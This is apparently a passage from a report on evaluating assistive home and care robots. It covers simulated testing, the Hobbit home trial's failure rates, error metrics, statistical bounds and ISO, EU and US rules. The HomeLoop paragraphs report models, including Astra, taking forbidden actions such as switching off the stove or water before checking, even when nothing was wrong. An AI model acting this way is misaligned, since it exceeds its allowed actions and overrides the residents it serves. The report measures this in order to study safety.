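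A system that performs well on recordings may not perform as well with its intended users. Yang, Neef and Bruno (2026), in *Live Life to Your Fullest*, point out that many datasets for recognising everyday activities contain too few older adults, who may move at different speeds and in different ways. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that video datasets of falls are small and mostly staged. Recordings also cannot show how a person would have reacted to the robot. For example, a woman recorded crossing her kitchen might have turned round if the robot had offered her tea.

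Designers can simulate an impairment by adding errors to recordings, such as jerks of the joystick or an outdated memory of what is in the cupboard, and increasing them until the software fails. They should not generate these errors with the user model's own formula, because the model would then fit the simulated users perfectly. Healthy volunteers can also wear weights or glasses that blur their vision. This may expose an awkward control, but the volunteers have not had years to adapt to a tremor or poor sight, as many real users have.

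Simulations can also stage dangers that nobody would create in a real kitchen. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models that interpret images and text controlled a robot in a simulated house. In four of the 20 tasks, the same smoke alarm went off for different reasons: a pan was about to catch fire, a pan was already burning, someone was cooking normally, or the sensor was faulty. The danger kept developing while the robot investigated, and the overheating pan caught fire 170 seconds after the alarm.

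The best model, Astra, fully succeeded in 12 of the 20 tasks in each of two runs. Across all six models, more than twice as many failures involved a forbidden intervention as involved a missed one. Three models, including Astra, switched off the stove or the water before taking a single picture, even when nothing was wrong. The simulated residents followed scripts, so the test does not show how a confused or frightened person would react to such a robot.

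### Hidden operators and supervised trials

In a hidden-operator (Wizard of Oz) study, a person secretly makes decisions that participants attribute to the robot. A builder can use one to find out whether people welcome an offer of tea, and how they refuse it, before writing any inference software. The operator will usually understand people better than the software would, which makes the planned system look too good. The operator could correct for this by deliberately making mistakes as often as the software did on the recordings.

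Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* to study a robot arm that people direct by looking at objects. They sent an online survey to people with severe motor disabilities, their families and friends, and medical professionals, but only people without motor impairments used the real arm. One aim was to find how long someone should have to look at an object to select it. The answer may differ for a user with drooping eyelids or fatigue, which the researchers list as problems for eye tracking.

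Before intended users try the robot, the team should check its emergency stop, its distance from people and its recovery from faults. During the trials, a supervisor can step in when something goes wrong, but should record each intervention as a failure. *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026) describes a robot that led older adults through physical tests. When it failed to tell one participant to start standing up from a chair, a therapist gave the signal instead. A count of completed tests would not have shown this failure. Another participant, who had recently had a stroke, found the robot's instructions hard to understand.

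Trials with users can also reveal behaviour that the designers misunderstood. The feeding robot in *WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to decide when to bring food closer. In an earlier phase of the study, participants accidentally stopped the robot by opening their mouths as the food approached. For the final phase, in the homes of two people with motor impairments, the team made the robot finish its movement once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. This prevents accidental stops, but the timing software can no longer stop the robot if the person changes her mind at the last moment, so the robot needs another way to detect a refusal.

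Few robots have gone on to be used repeatedly at home. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes one exception, in which people with paralysis used muscle signals to control a mobile robot arm at home over an extended period. They tried it on a wide range of everyday tasks, including some personal to them.

### Three weeks at home with Hobbit

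The Hobbit trial in 2015 is one of the most informative home tests because its researchers documented the failures in detail. Hobbit was a wheeled robot with one arm, a touchscreen, and software that recognised speech and gestures. It could patrol the home, call for help, give reminders, pick things up from the floor and play games. Eighteen older people who lived alone in Austria, Greece and Sweden each had one for three weeks (Bajones, 2023, *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction*). The main results cover 16 of these people, aged 75 to 89, 14 of them women. All had at least one moderate impairment of sight, hearing or movement.

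The researchers excluded people who could not understand the robot because of a condition such as advanced Alzheimer's disease. They also excluded homes with stairs or free-roaming pets. In the remaining homes, they sometimes removed carpets and mirrors or fitted ramps over thresholds. Participants could phone the team at any time. The results therefore come from suitable homes with a lot of support, and they provide little evidence about people with dementia.

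Even so, much of the robot often failed. The table shows how selected functions performed over the 268 days on which the robots were in use:

| Function | Days it did not work | Days it worked partly | Days it worked fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot | 21 | 39 | 208 |
| Go to a chosen place | 24 | 61 | 183 |
| Call for help | 31 | 82 | 155 |
| Give reminders | 103 | 147 | 18 |
| Pick up an object | 167 | 87 | 14 |

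The emergency function worked fully on 58 per cent of days. Bajones gives higher figures, 71 per cent for the first part of the trial and 76 per cent for the second, apparently because he counts each day the function partly worked as half a day. Anyone comparing products should ask how each maker defines "working".

The Hobbit robots started 555 emergency calls automatically, about two for each day of use, and users started another 94. No real emergency occurred. Many of the false alarms came from the fall detector or from fitness exercises that the software classified as a gesture for help. The trial therefore gives a good idea of how often Hobbit raised false alarms, but no evidence of how often it would have missed a real fall. One participant pointed out that if she were lying on the floor, "I wouldn't be able to press the red SOS-button."

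Hobbit also made a simple error in inferring users' goals. When users reached for the touchscreen, the software often interpreted the movement as a gesture telling the robot to come closer. Bajones suggests waiting up to 0.2 seconds to see whether a touch follows. The false gestures distorted the usage records, which at first made gestures look like the most popular way to control the robot. In interviews, almost all users said they mainly used the touchscreen and call buttons because speech and gestures often failed.

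Users also cancelled nearly every command about half the time, sometimes because the robot had set off without explaining why. Some may have used its "break" function to get rid of reminders. When the robot didn't respond, users could not always tell whether the mistake was theirs or the robot's. Many felt obliged to try it every day because they were in a study, so their usage overstates how much they needed it.

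Most participants found Hobbit easy to use, but none felt that it had helped them with something they would have struggled to do alone, and most saw it as more of a toy than an aid. After the trial, 10 of the 16 had a more negative attitude to emotions in interactions with robots than before. The team changed the software during the trial because the robot's repeated offers to return favours annoyed users, so later participants tested a different version of the robot from earlier ones.

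### Which errors to count

Average accuracy would have hidden many of Hobbit's problems, because it gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose two systems each handle 900 requests for drinks and 100 for tablets:

| System | Wrong drinks | Wrong tablets | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 20 | 96.2% |
| B | 45 | 2 | 95.3% |

System A has the higher accuracy but makes ten times as many mistakes with tablets. An average over users can be just as misleading. If a system is right 98 per cent of the time for nine users in ten, but only 60 per cent of the time for the tenth, who has a severe tremor, its overall accuracy is still 94 per cent.

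A high success rate can also hide unsafe behaviour. ElMallah and colleagues cite a test of household chores in which GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 81.3 per cent of the tasks but only 33.8 per cent safely.

A test report should therefore include at least these measures:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions per day | Actions that hurt someone, or would have if nobody had intervened, divided by days of use |
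| Missed requests for help | Requests the system failed to recognise, divided by all requests for help |
| False alarms per person per day | Calls for help that nobody needed, divided by people and days |
| Time to correct an error | Time from the wrong action until the system stops or does the right thing, with the slowest cases as well as the median |
| Results by impairment | Every measure above for each type and severity of impairment, with the number of people in each group |

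The system's log records only the requests it recognised. To find the ones it missed, carers can keep a separate diary, and testers can stage calls from the floor, from another room and in a weak voice. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also recommend recording near misses, changes in carers' workload, and how often people mute, pause or opt out of the system. If builders use the same measures in the laboratory and in the home, they can see which results get worse.

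### How much an error-free trial proves

Suppose a robot completes 300 trials without a harmful error. The rule of thumb for injury reports, 3 divided by the number of cases, also works here. More exactly, the 95 per cent upper limit is the error rate p at which 300 independent trials would have only a 5 per cent chance of containing no error, so that (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

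At 20 actions a day, the robot performs 7,300 actions a year, so the result is compatible with up to 73 harmful errors a year. The true number may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. A single error in the 300 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent, or 115 errors a year. Lowering the limit to one error a year would require about 21,900 trials without an error, which 30 homes could provide in about five weeks.

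Trials with the same person are rarely independent, because a robot that misinterprets her once is likely to do so again. A standard correction gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative:

effective number of trials = number of trials ÷ [1 + (trials per person − 1) × r]

Here r measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. If ten people each did 30 trials and r is 0.1, the 300 trials give only as much information as 77 independent ones. The upper limit rises to 3.8 per cent, or about 280 errors a year.

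The trials also have to represent the people and conditions the robot will meet. If it works badly for one user in ten, a study with ten people has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of including no such user. If only 30 of the 300 trials involved people with a severe tremor, the upper limit on the error rate for that group is about 10 per cent, even if the robot made no errors in those trials. A major software update also makes earlier trials weaker evidence. For the most dangerous actions, testing a fixed safeguard, such as the locked dispenser, is usually easier than showing that the robot almost never makes a mistake.

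### Safety standards for care robots

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for personal care robots. The 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. The maker has to identify hazards, assess the risks, and reduce them first through design, then through protective devices, and finally through instructions for use.

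The 2014 edition includes hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions, so it covers a wrong inference if acting on it could hurt someone. But it does not set a maximum error rate for inferred goals or a method for measuring one. A robot that moves slowly and gently could therefore meet the standard even if it often brought the wrong item.

A second edition was still awaiting final approval in June 2026. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, it will apply to service robots for personal and professional use and set requirements based on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. It is not intended for medical robots, so their makers need other standards as well.

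IEC 63310, published in 2025, sets performance criteria for robots that support older or disabled people in connected homes, while ISO 13482 covers robot safety. Neither appears to require the goal inference tests described above, so certification to either standard is not evidence that a robot infers its user's goals correctly.

### What EU law requires

In the EU, the rules depend mainly on what a product does and what its maker sells it for:

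| Product | Main EU product rules |
|---|---|
| Robot arm sold to compensate for paralysis | Medical Device Regulation, with machinery requirements where they are more specific |
| Mobile robot sold to fetch and carry at home | Machinery Regulation, unless it counts as a household appliance under the rules for electrical or radio equipment |
| Speaker sold for conversation and reminders | Radio Equipment Directive and General Product Safety Regulation |

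The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Makers must assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse. Where relevant, a robot with some autonomy must respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way they can understand. This requirement supports showing users the inferred goal, though the regulation sets no limit on how often that goal may be wrong. An independent body must assess any machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function, such as deciding when to stop for a person.

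A standard can help a maker show compliance only after the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia links the draft of the new ISO 13482 to both the old directive and the new regulation, but that link alone does not give the draft the status of a cited standard.

The Medical Device Regulation, 2017/745, applies if the maker intends the product for a medical purpose, which includes monitoring a disease or compensating for a disability. The same robotic arm could therefore be a medical device when sold to people with paralysis and an ordinary machine when sold to hobbyists. The maker of a medical device must provide clinical evidence, monitor the device after sale and report serious incidents. Makers can usually assess devices in the lowest risk class themselves, and this class may include a simple assistive arm. Software that informs decisions about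 diagnosis or treatment normally falls into a higher class and needs an independent assessment.

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, can apply on top of these rules. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban can apply even if the maker did not intend the distortion. For example, it could cover an AI companion that used a lonely woman's memory loss to sell her the same expensive subscription every week. A mistake, such as a robot bringing her tea instead of her tablets, would not count as exploitation.

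The Act also has stricter rules for *high-risk* AI. An AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an independent assessment. It can also be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as emotion recognition. The Act defines this as inferring a person's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which can include data about behaviour. On a broad reading, this could cover a robot that infers from a woman's movements that she wants tea. But the examples in the Act's introduction are all emotions, such as sadness and anger, so a narrower reading is also possible. Builders would benefit from getting legal advice on this point early.

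The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks to vulnerable groups, use suitably representative data, keep logs, allow human oversight and state how accurate the system is. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Makers should check the amended text, particularly on how the Act applies to machinery. For a product that is neither machinery nor a medical device, the General Product Safety Regulation still requires makers to consider older and disabled users and any functions that learn or predict.

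### What US law requires

The United States has no general federal law on AI products comparable to the AI Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a robot or assistant as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect how the body works. The FDA may not actively regulate a low-risk product that only encourages exercise or healthy habits.

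The requirements depend largely on how a device is classified. The FDA places daily activity aids, such as special eating utensils for patients, in its lowest risk class and does not normally review them before sale. It has a separate, higher-risk category for systems that store prescribed medicines at home, remind the patient and release each dose on a schedule set by a health professional. A robot that brings a cup and a dispenser that releases tablets can therefore face different requirements, even if they use the same software to infer what the person wants. A maker can also change a household robot's legal category just by making medical claims about it.

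A home robot without a medical purpose is normally a consumer product. The Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve such products before sale, but companies must report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that makes misleading claims, for instance about how reliably its robot detects falls.

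States add their own rules. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions that simulate a lasting relationship to tell users that they are not human and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The law could apply to a companion device such as ElliQ, but it does not require the maker to measure how often the device misses a call for help after a fall.
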